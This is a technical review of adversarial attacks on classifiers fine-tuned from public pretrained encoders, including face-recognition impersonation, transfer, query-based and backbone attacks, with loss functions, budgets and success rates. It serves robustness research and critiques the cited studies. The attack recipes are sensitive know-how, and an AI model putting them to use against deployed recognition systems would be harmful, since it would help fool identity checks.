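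For example, suppose two classes have weights of 0.03 and 0.01 on the feature. When the feature's value is 24, which is typical of the largest feature in a normal face photograph, the scores are 0.72 and 0.24, and softmax gives the first class a probability of 62%. When the value is 1,000, the scores are 30 and 10, and the probability is above 99.9999%.

To create such an input, Rezaei and Liu start from a blank image and minimise

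L(x) = γ · (F(x)ᵢ − 1000)² + β · Σ over l ≠ i of max(F(x)ₗ, 0)²

where F(x)ᵢ is feature i of the public encoder. Minimising the first term brings feature i close to 1,000. Minimising the second brings the others down to zero or below, and values below zero are harmless because the network replaces them with zero. The constants γ = 1 and β = 0.01 give most of the weight to feature i. The attacker can repeat this for each of the encoder's 4,096 features and reuse the resulting images against every model built on the same encoder.

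Rezaei and Liu tested this on face-recognition models built from VGG-Face with a frozen encoder. A model that recognised five people identified 87.82% of the crafted images as one of them with at least 99% confidence, compared with 79.16% for a model that recognised 20. The attack also worked on speech models, which accepted 98.21% of the crafted inputs when they recognised five spoken commands and 84.17% when they recognised fifteen. Some of this success reflects how readily such models accept unrelated inputs, since photographs of strangers also passed as one of the five people 12.60% of the time.

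The ZOO attack, which estimates gradients from queries, reached 76.12% on the five-person model but needed about a million queries. Rezaei and Liu's attacker needs one query per attempt. Limiting the number of attempts, the usual protection against guessing, would not help much when the first attempt works more than three times out of four.

Still, the attack has serious weaknesses. It sets no limit on how much the image can change, so its inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and a person would see that something was wrong with them. The attacker also has little control over whom they impersonate. It took 413 images to trigger each of 20 people at least once, and 2,836 when some people had far more training photographs than others. The enormous feature value is also easy to detect, since the largest value Rezaei and Liu observed among normal faces was 47.22. When they limited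 the crafted feature to 50 instead of 1,000, the success rate dropped to 0.0007%.

### The headless attack

*Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses small perturbations and no target image. The attacker cannot see the final classification layer, the "head" of the title, and does not know the downstream classes or how many there are. The attacker also sends no queries before submitting the finished image.

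Abdelkader and colleagues first tested whether an attacker needs a head. They crafted adversarial examples on one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another with the same architecture. Their attack used the distance between an image's features and the average features of each class instead of the head's scores. It reduced the second network's accuracy to 10.57% at ε = 8/255 in L∞, compared with 11.01% for ordinary PGD using the head. The attack therefore worked without the head, although computing the averages still required labelled images.

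Their label-blind attack replaces those labels with the ones that come with the public model. The attacker runs the clean image through the original ImageNet classifier, including its head, and picks a class that it ranks highly but not first. PGD then moves the image towards that class. The image need not show anything from ImageNet. PGD might move a photograph of a deer from one irrelevant ImageNet class towards another, and the resulting change in its features may also take it across a boundary in the victim's head. Classes to which the ImageNet head assigned a high probability worked better as targets than unlikely ones, probably because the features do not have to move as far.

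The victim was an ImageNet model with a frozen encoder and a new last layer for CIFAR-10. The paper calls the network ResNet-50 in one sentence and ResNet-18 in others. With ε = 8/255 and 80 steps, the attack raised the victim's error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so noise accounts for about half of the increase. If the images the victim already got wrong stayed wrong, the attack fooled it on about 57% of the others, and noise fooled it on about 29%.

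This success is puzzling at first because Wang and colleagues had also attacked source models through their original heads, and fewer than 0.3% of the resulting adversarial examples fooled the fine-tuned models. They attributed this low rate to the change of head, but Abdelkader and colleagues' victim model also had a new head.

The size of the changes probably explains most of the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues used a method by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest sufficient change, whereas the label-blind attack runs for up to 80 steps and can use its whole budget. The iris model supports this explanation. Deleting 2% of the pixels was enough to confuse it, yet it also withstood nearly all the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method, so the changes in them must have been very slight. The 0.3% result is therefore good evidence that minimal adversarial examples stop working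 when the head is replaced, but it does not show that the original head is useless to an attacker.

### When the copied layers change

All of these attacks are limited by their assumption that the victim's copied layers are frozen. The attacker calculates with the public weights, so the results apply to the victim only to the extent that it still has those weights. Rezaei and Liu found that their attack weakened as they retrained more layers, though it remained effective on their small dataset, where retraining also reduced the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues' identification method also became less accurate with retraining. The drop was largest for networks with batch normalisation layers, because these rescale features using running averages that fine-tuning updates along with the weights.

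But a developer can update every layer without changing any of them much. Wang and colleagues trained a second PyTorch model on ants and bees, this time with no frozen layers, and their targeted attack still fooled it 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the model with the frozen encoder. This is probably because training had barely changed the weights. The tutorial trains for 25 passes through the data with a learning rate, or step size, of 0.001. The flower model, which resisted the attack far better, was trained for 150 passes at a rate of 0.01.

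With only two classes, a targeted attack is equivalent to an untargeted one, so the 87.4% should be compared with the flower model's untargeted rate of 37.25%, not its targeted rate of 1.1%. The gap is still large, even though the attack on the PyTorch model had a smaller budget. A developer who reports only that they fine-tuned the whole model has therefore said little about how vulnerable it is to these attacks.

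*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) reported a result similar to the PyTorch one. It showed that an attack designed for models with a retrained last layer could also fool models fine-tuned end to end. Models trained from random weights were much more robust to the attack but often much less accurate.

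## What fine-tuning every layer does to robustness

A developer who retrains every layer no longer gives attackers an exact copy of most of the model, but the retrained network started as a copy of a public one and may still have much in common with it. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch for the same task. Fine-tuning made a network harder to fool with FGSM computed on its own weights, but much easier to fool with adversarial examples made on its source model.

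### The 2020 experiments

Zhang and colleagues crafted the examples on one network, Model A, and used them to attack another, Model B. They trained Model B from scratch, fine-tuned it from Model A, or fine-tuned it from the same source model as Model A, which they call common initialisation.

The tasks were classifying digits and other small images, all 32 by 32 pixels. The digits came from MNIST, USPS (scanned from American mail) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). These three datasets have the same ten labels, so the attacker avoids the label mismatch that the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues is meant to handle.

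Fine-tuning improved robustness to white-box FGSM attacks. With SVHN as the source task, MNIST as the downstream task and ε = 0.125, robust accuracy was 50.86% for the network trained from scratch and 84.96% for the fine-tuned one, which made less than a third as many errors.

Fine-tuning every layer had the opposite effect on robustness to adversarial examples made on Model A. With MNIST as the source task, USPS as the downstream task and the same ε, the network trained from scratch classified over 80% of these examples correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.59% with common initialisation, where the network and Model A started from the same initial weights, and to 17.53% when the network was fine-tuned from Model A's trained weights. Random guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right.

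### The metric γ

To put both kinds of attack into one number, Zhang and colleagues defined

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

where a_b is the victim's robust accuracy under the black-box attack and a_w its robust accuracy under the white-box attack. A large positive γ means that the examples from Model A do much less damage than examples made on the victim itself. A value near zero means that they do about as much.

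To use invented numbers, a network trained from scratch might have a_w = 40% and a_b = 70%, so γ = (70 − 40)/40 = 0.75. A fine-tuned network might have a_w = 60% and a_b = 30%, so γ = (30 − 60)/60 = −0.5. The negative value means the attacker without the victim's weights did better than the one with them.

A negative γ should be impossible, because an attacker with the victim's weights can find any adversarial example that an attacker without them could. A negative value therefore shows that the white-box attack was not the best one possible. Similarly, examples made on Model A reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy on USPS to 17.53%, so its true white-box robust accuracy at ε = 0.125 is at most that, regardless of the accuracy measured under FGSM.

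The metric has two other weaknesses. First, it falls when a_w rises, even if the black-box attack has not changed. Suppose a_b is 60% for two networks, while a_w is 30% for one and 60% for the other. Then γ drops from 1 to 0, which looks like a big increase in transfer, although the borrowed examples fool both networks equally often. Second, γ is undefined when a_w is zero, and a strong white-box attack reduces a_w to roughly zero on any network that has not been hardened. So γ is useful only with a fairly weak white-box attack, and it is better to look at a_b and a_w separately.

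### How both results can be true

Fine-tuning every layer could make a network more robust to white-box attacks but less robust to transferred ones. Two of the quantities that Demontis and colleagues identified, the size of the victim's gradients and their alignment with the surrogate's, suggest how this could happen. A white-box attack uses the victim's own gradient, so alignment is perfect and its success depends mainly on size. The success of a transferred example depends on both. If fine-tuning shrinks the gradients but leaves them pointing the same way as the source model's, the white-box attack gets weaker and the transferred one can get stronger.

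Linear classifiers with two input features are enough to show this. Suppose ε is 0.2 and FGSM on the source model lowers the first feature and raises the second.

| Victim | Weights | Drop in score under white-box FGSM | Drop in score under the source model's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | (2, 1) | 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6 | 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned | (1, −1) | 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4 | 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4 |

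The fine-tuned classifier loses less than the other classifier under the white-box attack but twice as much under the borrowed example. This is a plausible account of the digit results, but confirming it would require measuring the gradients of both networks. Small, well-aligned gradients also cannot produce a negative γ, because in a linear classifier a borrowed example can match the white-box attack but never beat it. A negative γ requires the white-box attack to fail in some way.

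### Similar source tasks

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, which change one part of the set-up at a time. The most important result was that the more similar the source task was to the downstream task, the more robust the fine-tuned network was to white-box FGSM, but the more easily adversarial examples made on the source model fooled it.

Developers usually look for a source model trained on a similar task, because it tends to give better accuracy from less data. But a network probably needs to change less when the new task resembles the old one, which would leave its gradients closer to the source model's. If so, the public model that suits the developer best is also the attacker's best surrogate.

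An independent study of larger images supports part of this. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs (512 × 512 pixels), 14 conditions in chest X-rays (256 × 256 pixels), and cancer in lymph node tissue. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. The attacker trained a surrogate on the same medical data as the victim and crafted adversarial examples with FGSM and PGD, changing each pixel by at most about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale.

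They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the network ranks every pair the wrong way round. The averages below are for victims and surrogates of the same architecture.

| Victim's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
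|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

This is the common-initialisation set-up. On the retinal photographs, attacks from a surrogate that started from random weights reduced the pre-trained victim's AUC from 0.94 to 0.80, while attacks from one that started from the ImageNet weights reduced it to 0.00.

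Bortsova and colleagues compared pairs of pre-trained networks with pairs of randomly initialised ones. Pre-training increased transfer for retinal images and X-rays but reduced it for lymph-node images, where AUC was 0.61 for pre-trained pairs and 0.41 for random ones. They noticed that the increase was largest where pre-training had improved clean performance most, and that transfer fell where pre-training had brought no improvement. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three applications.

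The reversal matters less to a developer who has already fine-tuned a public model. An attacker is still better off starting from the public weights, because the pre-trained surrogate was the better choice against a pre-trained victim in all three applications, including lymph nodes (0.61 against 0.71).

More surprisingly, pre-training also helps attacks transfer between different architectures. With Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, adversarial examples made on one network reduced the other's AUC on retinal photographs to 0.24 when both were pre-trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.55 when both started from random weights. The two networks have no weights in common, so copied weights cannot explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that networks trained on ImageNet learn similar features and keep some of them through fine-tuning. If so, part of the vulnerability comes from the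 source data, and keeping the name of the source model secret would not be enough to remove it.

The study gave its attacker the victim's own training data, which attackers of most private systems would not have. When the surrogate had the same architecture but was trained on a different half of the data, the attack was substantially weaker in all three applications.

### Is the white-box gain real?

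The white-box half of the 2020 result depends on FGSM, which takes a single step. A network that withstands that step may be robust, or its gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to where the loss is high, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of them claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

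Ordinary fine-tuning is not a deliberate defence like those, but Athalye and colleagues point out that a network can also mask its gradients by accident. This can happen through vanishing gradients, which *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes as gradients too small for an attack's computations. FGSM uses only the sign of each component, so small gradients don't weaken it as long as the signs are right. But it can fail when the network is extremely confident. Suppose the true class scores 20 points more than the only alternative. Its probability is then about 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1 at ordinary 32-bit precision. Part or all of the gradient disappears, and FGSM moves the pixels in the wrong directions or does not move them at all. An attacker can recover the gradient by scaling the scores down before computing the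 loss, and the network then turns out to be no more robust than before.

A more ordinary problem is that the gradient computed at the original image may no longer be accurate at a distance of 0.125. PGD avoids this problem by taking small steps.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has failed because of the gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed. The 2021 paper on differential privacy includes a check that is well suited to fine-tuned models: a white-box attack should beat examples transferred from a similar substitute. A source model is about as similar a substitute as an attacker could get, so a negative γ means that the white-box attack has failed this check. It does not show which of the two problems caused the failure.

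The simplest test is to repeat the experiment with a stronger attack. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when a stronger attack replaces a weak one. Davchev, Korres and colleagues ran almost the right comparison in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019), a year before Zhang and colleagues published theirs. They trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from scratch, and fine-tuned others from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The attack budget was 8/256 of the pixel range. The black-box examples came from a DenseNet trained separately on CIFAR-10, so they did not exploit the source model.

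| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Black-box FGSM | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 92.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuned, every layer | 92.6% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuned, last block | 91.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 41.1% | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 73.1% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 33.5% | 30.2% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning every layer made almost no difference to robustness. It did not help against FGSM, and PGD reduced the accuracy of all four networks to zero. This does not contradict the digit results, because the datasets and budgets differ, and CIFAR-10 has enough training images that fine-tuning did not improve clean accuracy either. But it shows that fine-tuning does not always improve white-box robustness, even when the source task is closely related.

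The table also shows that a weak white-box attack such as FGSM can produce a negative γ even for an undefended network. Against the network trained from scratch, which has no connection to the surrogate, PGD examples transferred from the DenseNet left 12.6% accuracy and FGSM with full access left 20.0%. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives γ = −0.37.

One network that Davchev and colleagues trained on FGSM examples was a more extreme case. It scored 88.5% under white-box FGSM, slightly more than its 87.4% on clean images, but only 0.2% under PGD. Ordinary fine-tuning is a different procedure, so the 84.96% that Zhang and colleagues measured might not fall as far under PGD. Still, a network can score high under FGSM and have almost no robustness.

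Tests that use PGD can also be unsound. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) attacked ImageNet models fine-tuned for digits and for CIFAR, with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. The lowest accuracy of its ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was 23.02% under FGSM and 23.20% under PGD. For DenseNet, the lowest accuracies on CIFAR-100 and SVHN were the same under random noise as under FGSM, to two decimal places. Attacks that follow the gradient should reduce accuracy much more than noise does, so there is probably a fault in the gradients, the code or the tables. The study also has no networks trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

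HKUST-KnowComp's *White-box and Black-box Attacks for Transfer Learning*, the repository that accompanies the 2020 paper, includes a few of the trained models, so anyone who wants to settle the matter for the digit tasks can start there. The gain from 50.86% to 84.96% is best described as resistance to FGSM until someone also attacks such models with PGD and with source-model examples. The loss on USPS is better established, because a successful attack proves that the weakness exists. A stronger attack could only lower the 17.53%, though it might also lower the 80% for the network trained from scratch and so narrow the gap.

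### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used larger images, a newer architecture and a stronger attack. They fine-tuned ViT-Base, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in nearly 22,000 classes). The five fine-tuning datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (objects), CUB-200 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (breeds). The attack was 15 steps of white-box PGD with a tiny budget of ε = 1/255, which is between 16 and 32 times smaller than 0.125, depending on how the pixels are scaled.

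They attacked each model repeatedly while it trained, every 50 steps at first. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 steps for most methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. On the other datasets, robust accuracy also generally peaked and then fell, although the fall was slight on CIFAR-10.

The early rise in robust accuracy is expected, because a network with a new, random classification layer gets almost every image wrong. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, so it starts near zero and rises as the network learns the task. Li and colleagues think the later fall happens because the network first relies on general features from pre-training, then gains the last few points of accuracy by picking up brittle patterns in the downstream data, the kind that Ilyas and colleagues identified.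 On Caltech-256 and the two fine-grained datasets, robustness dropped sharply as clean accuracy approached its final 10 points. A developer who stopped fine-tuning earlier would keep more robustness, but the network would be noticeably less accurate.

They support this explanation with a simple linear model, but the derivation has a flaw. In the model a classifier adds up d weak features, each correlated with the label with strength η, and fine-tuning increases the weights of k of them. They conclude that 99% accuracy requires

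η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

With d = 100, the formula gives a requirement of 0.233 if fine-tuning changes nothing and 0.165 if it changes every weight, which would mean that full fine-tuning lets a network reach the same accuracy with weaker, more fragile features. The 0.165 figure is wrong, because the formula treats the original and added contributions as independent although they come from the same features. When k = d, the update doubles every weight, which cannot change the sign of the score for any input, so the requirement stays at 0.233. The measured decline in robustness does not depend on this argument, but its cause is less certain.

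### Which methods keep the most

Li and colleagues compared seven ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and linear probing trains only the final classification layer. The other five are parameter-efficient methods, which train only 0.07% to 3.97% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. BitFit updates only the biases, the constants added inside each layer. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to the weights of the transformer's attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another. Adapter inserts small new layers between the existing ones, and Compacter does the same with more compressed weights. (IA)³ learns factors that scale the features up or down.

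Each method's score is the area under a curve that plots its clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. The curve includes only the moments during training at which no other moment had both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. A single moment with 90% clean and 25% robust accuracy would cover an area of 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
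|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit was best on both CIFAR datasets and a close second to Compacter on the other three. The paper concludes that methods which modify attention layers and other intermediate parts strike a better balance than those which change the whole network or only its periphery. Its results support this only loosely, because BitFit, which it counts as a peripheral method, did well on every dataset, while Adapter did worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. The abstract also overstates Compacter's lead on Caltech-256 as 57.5%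 above the average. The table gives 24%, and 57.5% is the figure for Stanford Dogs.

The score is based on a method's best results during fine-tuning, so it does not measure how robust the finished model will be. On Caltech-256, LoRA and Adapter lost robustness somewhat more gradually than BitFit, even though BitFit had the larger area. None of the seven methods is designed to preserve robustness, though some other methods are.

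### Comparing the two studies

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning increases white-box robustness, and Li and colleagues found that it eventually reduces it. Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared a finished fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch. Li and colleagues trained nothing from scratch and compared each network with itself at an earlier step. A network could lose more than half of its peak robustness during fine-tuning and still finish more robust than one trained from scratch.

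The two studies do roughly agree that robustness is better when the source and target tasks are similar. In the 2020 ablations, a more similar source task gave more white-box robustness. In the 2025 study, robustness declined least on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the pre-training data. Similarity may not explain that result, because CIFAR-10 is also the easiest of the five tasks, and ImageNet-21k also contains birds and dogs, the subjects of CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs. Those two tasks may differ from CIFAR-10 because their classes are hard to tell apart.

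Li and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work, so their ranking doesn't measure the danger that Zhang and colleagues found on USPS. The ranking might even be misleading there. BitFit changes only the source model's biases, and Compacter adds small layers around its frozen weights. These two methods scored best against an attacker who has the fine-tuned model, but they also leave the public source model almost intact inside it, which would help an attacker who has only the source model.

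## Attacks that know only the public source model

Zhang and colleagues designed their 2022 attack for someone who knows only that a developer fine-tuned the victim model from a public source model, and what data the source model was trained on. The attacker does not know which layers the developer retrained and may also be wrong about the architecture. For example, they may prepare the attack on a ResNet-50 when the victim was fine-tuned from a VGG-16, as long as both were pretrained on ImageNet. They can send the victim up to 2,100 queries per image and receive a score for every class.

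### A generator and a guided search

In the first stage, the attacker trains a second network, the generator, to fool the source model. The generator compresses an image x into a short vector z and then expands z into a perturbation. If E is the compressing half and D the expanding half, the adversarial example is

x′ = x + ε · tanh(D(E(x)))

The function tanh only gives values between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than ε. Training lowers the loss

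max( F_y(x′) − the largest F_k(x′) with k ≠ y, −κ )

where F stands for the source model's scores before softmax and y for the image's true class. The loss keeps falling until some wrong class leads the true one by a margin of κ. Mismatched labels cause no difficulty at this stage, because the attacker trains the generator on ImageNet images, which come with ImageNet labels.

The trained generator turns any image, including one from the downstream task, into an adversarial example in one pass. If that example fails to fool the victim model, the attacker begins the second stage, searching over z instead of the pixels because z has far fewer entries.

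At each step the attacker draws P random directions ν (P = 20 in the experiments). For each one they query the victim with the images that the generator produces from z + ν and z − ν. If the attacker's loss L is 1.9 for the first image and 2.3 for the second, z should move towards ν. Combining all the directions gives an estimate of the victim's gradient:

g = (β / σ²P) · Σ νᵢ · [L(z + νᵢ) − L(z − νᵢ)]

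Here σ sets the length of the random directions and β sets the overall scale. The attacker subtracts a multiple of g from z and repeats until the image fools the victim or the queries run out.

Purely random directions waste queries, since most of them hardly affect the victim's answer. The source model can suggest a better direction, and its gradient requires no queries. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw ν from a normal distribution with covariance σ²Σ, where

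Σ = (α/d) · I + (1 − α) · u·uᵀ

The vector u has length 1 and lies along the source model's gradient, d is the number of entries in z, and I is the identity matrix. When α = 1, the search does not use the source model. When α is small, most random directions lie close to the line through u. The attacker tries a step each way along every direction, so a rough gradient is good enough, and u can even point directly opposite to a useful direction.

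### Soft labels

To compute u, the attacker needs the image's true class in the source model's labels, which runs into the label mismatch described earlier. Zhang and colleagues solve this with soft labels. The soft label of a downstream class k is the source model's average prediction over images of that class:

s_k = (1/n_k) · Σ f_A(xⱼ), summed over the n_k images with label k

where f_A(xⱼ) is the list of probabilities that the source model assigns to its own classes for image xⱼ.

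For images of alarm clocks in an artistic collection, an ImageNet VGG-16 assigns an average probability of 54% to "analog clock", 14% to "stop watch" and 8% to "wall clock". The average probabilities over all classes form the soft label for "alarm clock". The attacker compares this label with the source model's prediction for the altered image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The gradient of that divergence with respect to z gives u.

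A soft label is less informative when the source model does not recognise the images. For clip-art pictures of beds, the three most likely ImageNet classes were "envelope" (10%), "cradle" (6%) and "studio couch" (5%).

Soft labels also require labelled images of each downstream class, which are not on the short list of what the attacker knows. Anyone can find pictures of alarm clocks, but an attacker may be unable to get labelled images of the faults that a factory's private inspection system detects. None of the paper's ablations varies the number of images used for each soft label, so it is unclear how many an attacker would need.

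### Results on everyday objects

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Office-Home, a dataset with 65 classes of everyday objects in four collections. The victims were VGG-16 networks, and perturbations were limited to ε = 8/255 in L∞. The fool rate below is the share of all test images on which the attack succeeded. It cannot exceed the victim's clean accuracy, because they attacked only images that the victim had classified correctly.

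| Collection | Clean accuracy | Same architecture, generator alone | Same architecture, with queries | Different architecture, generator alone | Different architecture, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 72.02% | 65.43% | 71.60% | 20.58% | 69.34% |
| Clip art | 76.17% | 16.04% | 48.80% | 8.25% | 45.36% |
| Products | 90.65% | 85.59% | 89.30% | 43.02% | 87.05% |
| Real-world photographs | 83.03% | 77.64% | 81.77% | 36.58% | 79.01% |

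When the source model had the victim's architecture, the generator alone fooled the victim on 85.59% of product images, or about 94% of those the victim had classified correctly. With a ResNet-50 as the source model, this fell to 43.02%, or about 47% of the correctly classified images. Queries then raised the overall rate to 87.05%, with an average of 227 queries per image. Matching the victim's architecture therefore helps a great deal when the attacker gets only one attempt, but much less when a few hundred queries are possible.

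Clip art was much harder to attack than the other collections, even with about 1,000 queries per image. Zhang and colleagues think this is because clip art looks least like ImageNet, so knowledge of the source model helps less. This fits their 2020 finding that adversarial examples transfer better when the source and downstream tasks are similar, though one unusual collection is not much evidence.

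Most of the attack's strength comes from the generator and the queries. An earlier method, TREMBA, runs a similar search without the source model's gradient. Adding that gradient through soft labels saved some queries but raised the untargeted fool rate by less than 4 percentage points in every test. Removing the generator and searching the pixels directly had a larger effect, cutting the fool rate on Art from 71.60% to 51.85% and raising the average number of queries from 68 to 989. An attacker who only needs the model to give any wrong label therefore loses fairly little without the labelled downstream images needed for soft labels.

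Soft labels help more when the attacker wants a particular label. In the targeted tests, the target label was "TV", and soft labels raised the fool rate by up to 12 percentage points. Targeted attacks were still much harder than untargeted ones. With queries and the right architecture, the fool rate ranged from 29.07% on clip art to 72.47% on real-world photographs. With the wrong architecture, it ranged from 12.90% to 39.49%, and attacks averaged more than 1,500 queries in every collection. The generator alone never exceeded 0.35% in that case. All of these figures are for one target class, and other classes may be easier or harder to reach.

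### Why these examples transfer

The generator is trained to fool the source model's original classification layer, which fine-tuning replaces. Its examples still often fooled the victim models, but under 0.3% of the examples that Wang and colleagues made using the original layer in 2018 did.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD on the source model, using soft labels, and it fooled the victim on 72.75% of product images, so the generator is not the main reason their attack works. One of the 2018 victims recognised faces and came from a face-recognition model, and the examples still failed even though the two tasks were very similar. The resemblance between everyday objects and ImageNet therefore does not fully explain the result either.

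The most likely explanation is how far the attacks push, as with the headless attack by Abdelkader and colleagues. PGD and the generator can use their whole budget, and the generator's loss rewards a lead of κ for the wrong class. This is an inference, because nobody has run both kinds of attack on the same victim models.

A strong effect on the source model does not guarantee that an attack will transfer to another architecture. With a ResNet-50 as the source model, single-step FGSM did better than 40-step PGD in all four collections, for example 26.46% against 17.00% on products. PGD probably overfitted its examples to the ResNet-50, as iterated FGSM did in the 2026 benchmark.

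The choice of surrogate also affects the attack's success rate. In a further test on Art, the victim was a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 80.04%. The generator alone fooled the victim on 49.38% of images when the surrogate was a ResNet-50, 22.63% when it was a DenseNet-161 and 12.14% when it was a VGG-16.

### Which other facts help an attacker

An attacker who knows more about the victim can fine-tune their own copy of the source model to resemble it. Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much this helps by making adversarial examples on one fine-tuned model and testing them on another from the same source, about 20,000 times in all. The two models could differ in three ways:

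- the tuning mode, meaning whether the developer updated the whole network or trained only new classification layers
- the downstream dataset
- the depth, meaning whether the developer added one new layer or three

For each kind of mismatch, the transferred attack was compared with a white-box attack on the victim. A mismatch in tuning mode weakened the transferred attack most, followed by a mismatch in dataset, and a mismatch in depth weakened it least.

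Finding out the tuning mode may not always be worth an attacker's effort. Against victims with a fully updated network, attacks from fine-tuned surrogates were much weaker, and it made almost no difference which of the three facts the attacker knew. The benefit of knowing the mode must therefore come mainly from victims whose encoder the developer did not update. A surrogate with the same unchanged encoder is identical to such a victim up to the new layers, while a fully updated surrogate is not. The identification tests from 2018 and 2021 also work best on these victims, so an attacker can often discover the mode when it is useful.

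Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack with no fine-tuned surrogate at all, which they call the backbone attack. It uses PGD to increase

1 − cos( B(x′), B(x) )

where B is the public encoder and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. PGD has to start from a random point inside the budget, because at x′ = x the similarity is already at its maximum and the gradient is zero.

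This attack took less preparation than attacks from fine-tuned surrogates, yet it beat almost all of them, whatever the victim's tuning mode, dataset or depth. It often came close to the white-box attack. This may be because fine-tuning moves the surrogate and the victim away from the source model in different directions, leaving each closer to the source model than to the other. That cannot fully explain the result, since some surrogates kept the source encoder unchanged. The examples made on those surrogates may have fit their new layers too closely.

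The backbone attack also changed the victim's predicted probabilities more than white-box attacks did. This is unsurprising, since nothing in its objective stops it once the label has changed. Such large shifts could make the altered images easier to detect.

The paper overstates two of its conclusions. The first is that the backbone attack outperforms "strong" query attacks with a sizeable budget. The comparison was with Square, a random-search method, which was allowed only 10 queries per image. The paper itself estimates that such methods need at least 1,000, so the result shows only that the backbone attack is better than a query attack with far fewer queries than it needs.

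The second claim is that having the source model's weights is equivalent to knowing everything else about the victim. The researchers tested this by training pairs of models with the same data and settings but different batch sizes, then using one model in each pair, the surrogate, to attack the other. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as the surrogate attack. But both models in each pair started from the same source weights, so an attacker with the surrogate had those weights too. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker who already has the source model gains little from learning how the developer tuned it. This is more worrying for a developer than the original claim, because keeping the dataset and training recipe secret would offer little protection.

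The absolute success rates should also be read with care, because they count every wrong answer on the test set, including mistakes that the victim makes on unaltered images. For the five source models pre-trained to colour black-and-white photographs, the average rate was 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time, so many of these victims may never have learned the task properly. For the other 16 source models, the average was 48% to 63% on CIFAR-10 and 64% to 85% on CIFAR-100. Comparisons between two attacks on the same victims are more reliable, because the victims' ordinary mistakes affect both rates.

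### Moving features away from their clean values

The backbone attack belongs to a family known as downstream-agnostic attacks, in which the attacker has a public encoder and no information about the downstream task. Most of these attacks share one objective, in which E now stands for the public encoder:

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: distance( E(x + δ), E(x) )

A downstream classifier's only input is the image's features. If the features change enough, the classifier is likely to give a different answer, even though the attacker does not know what the answers are.

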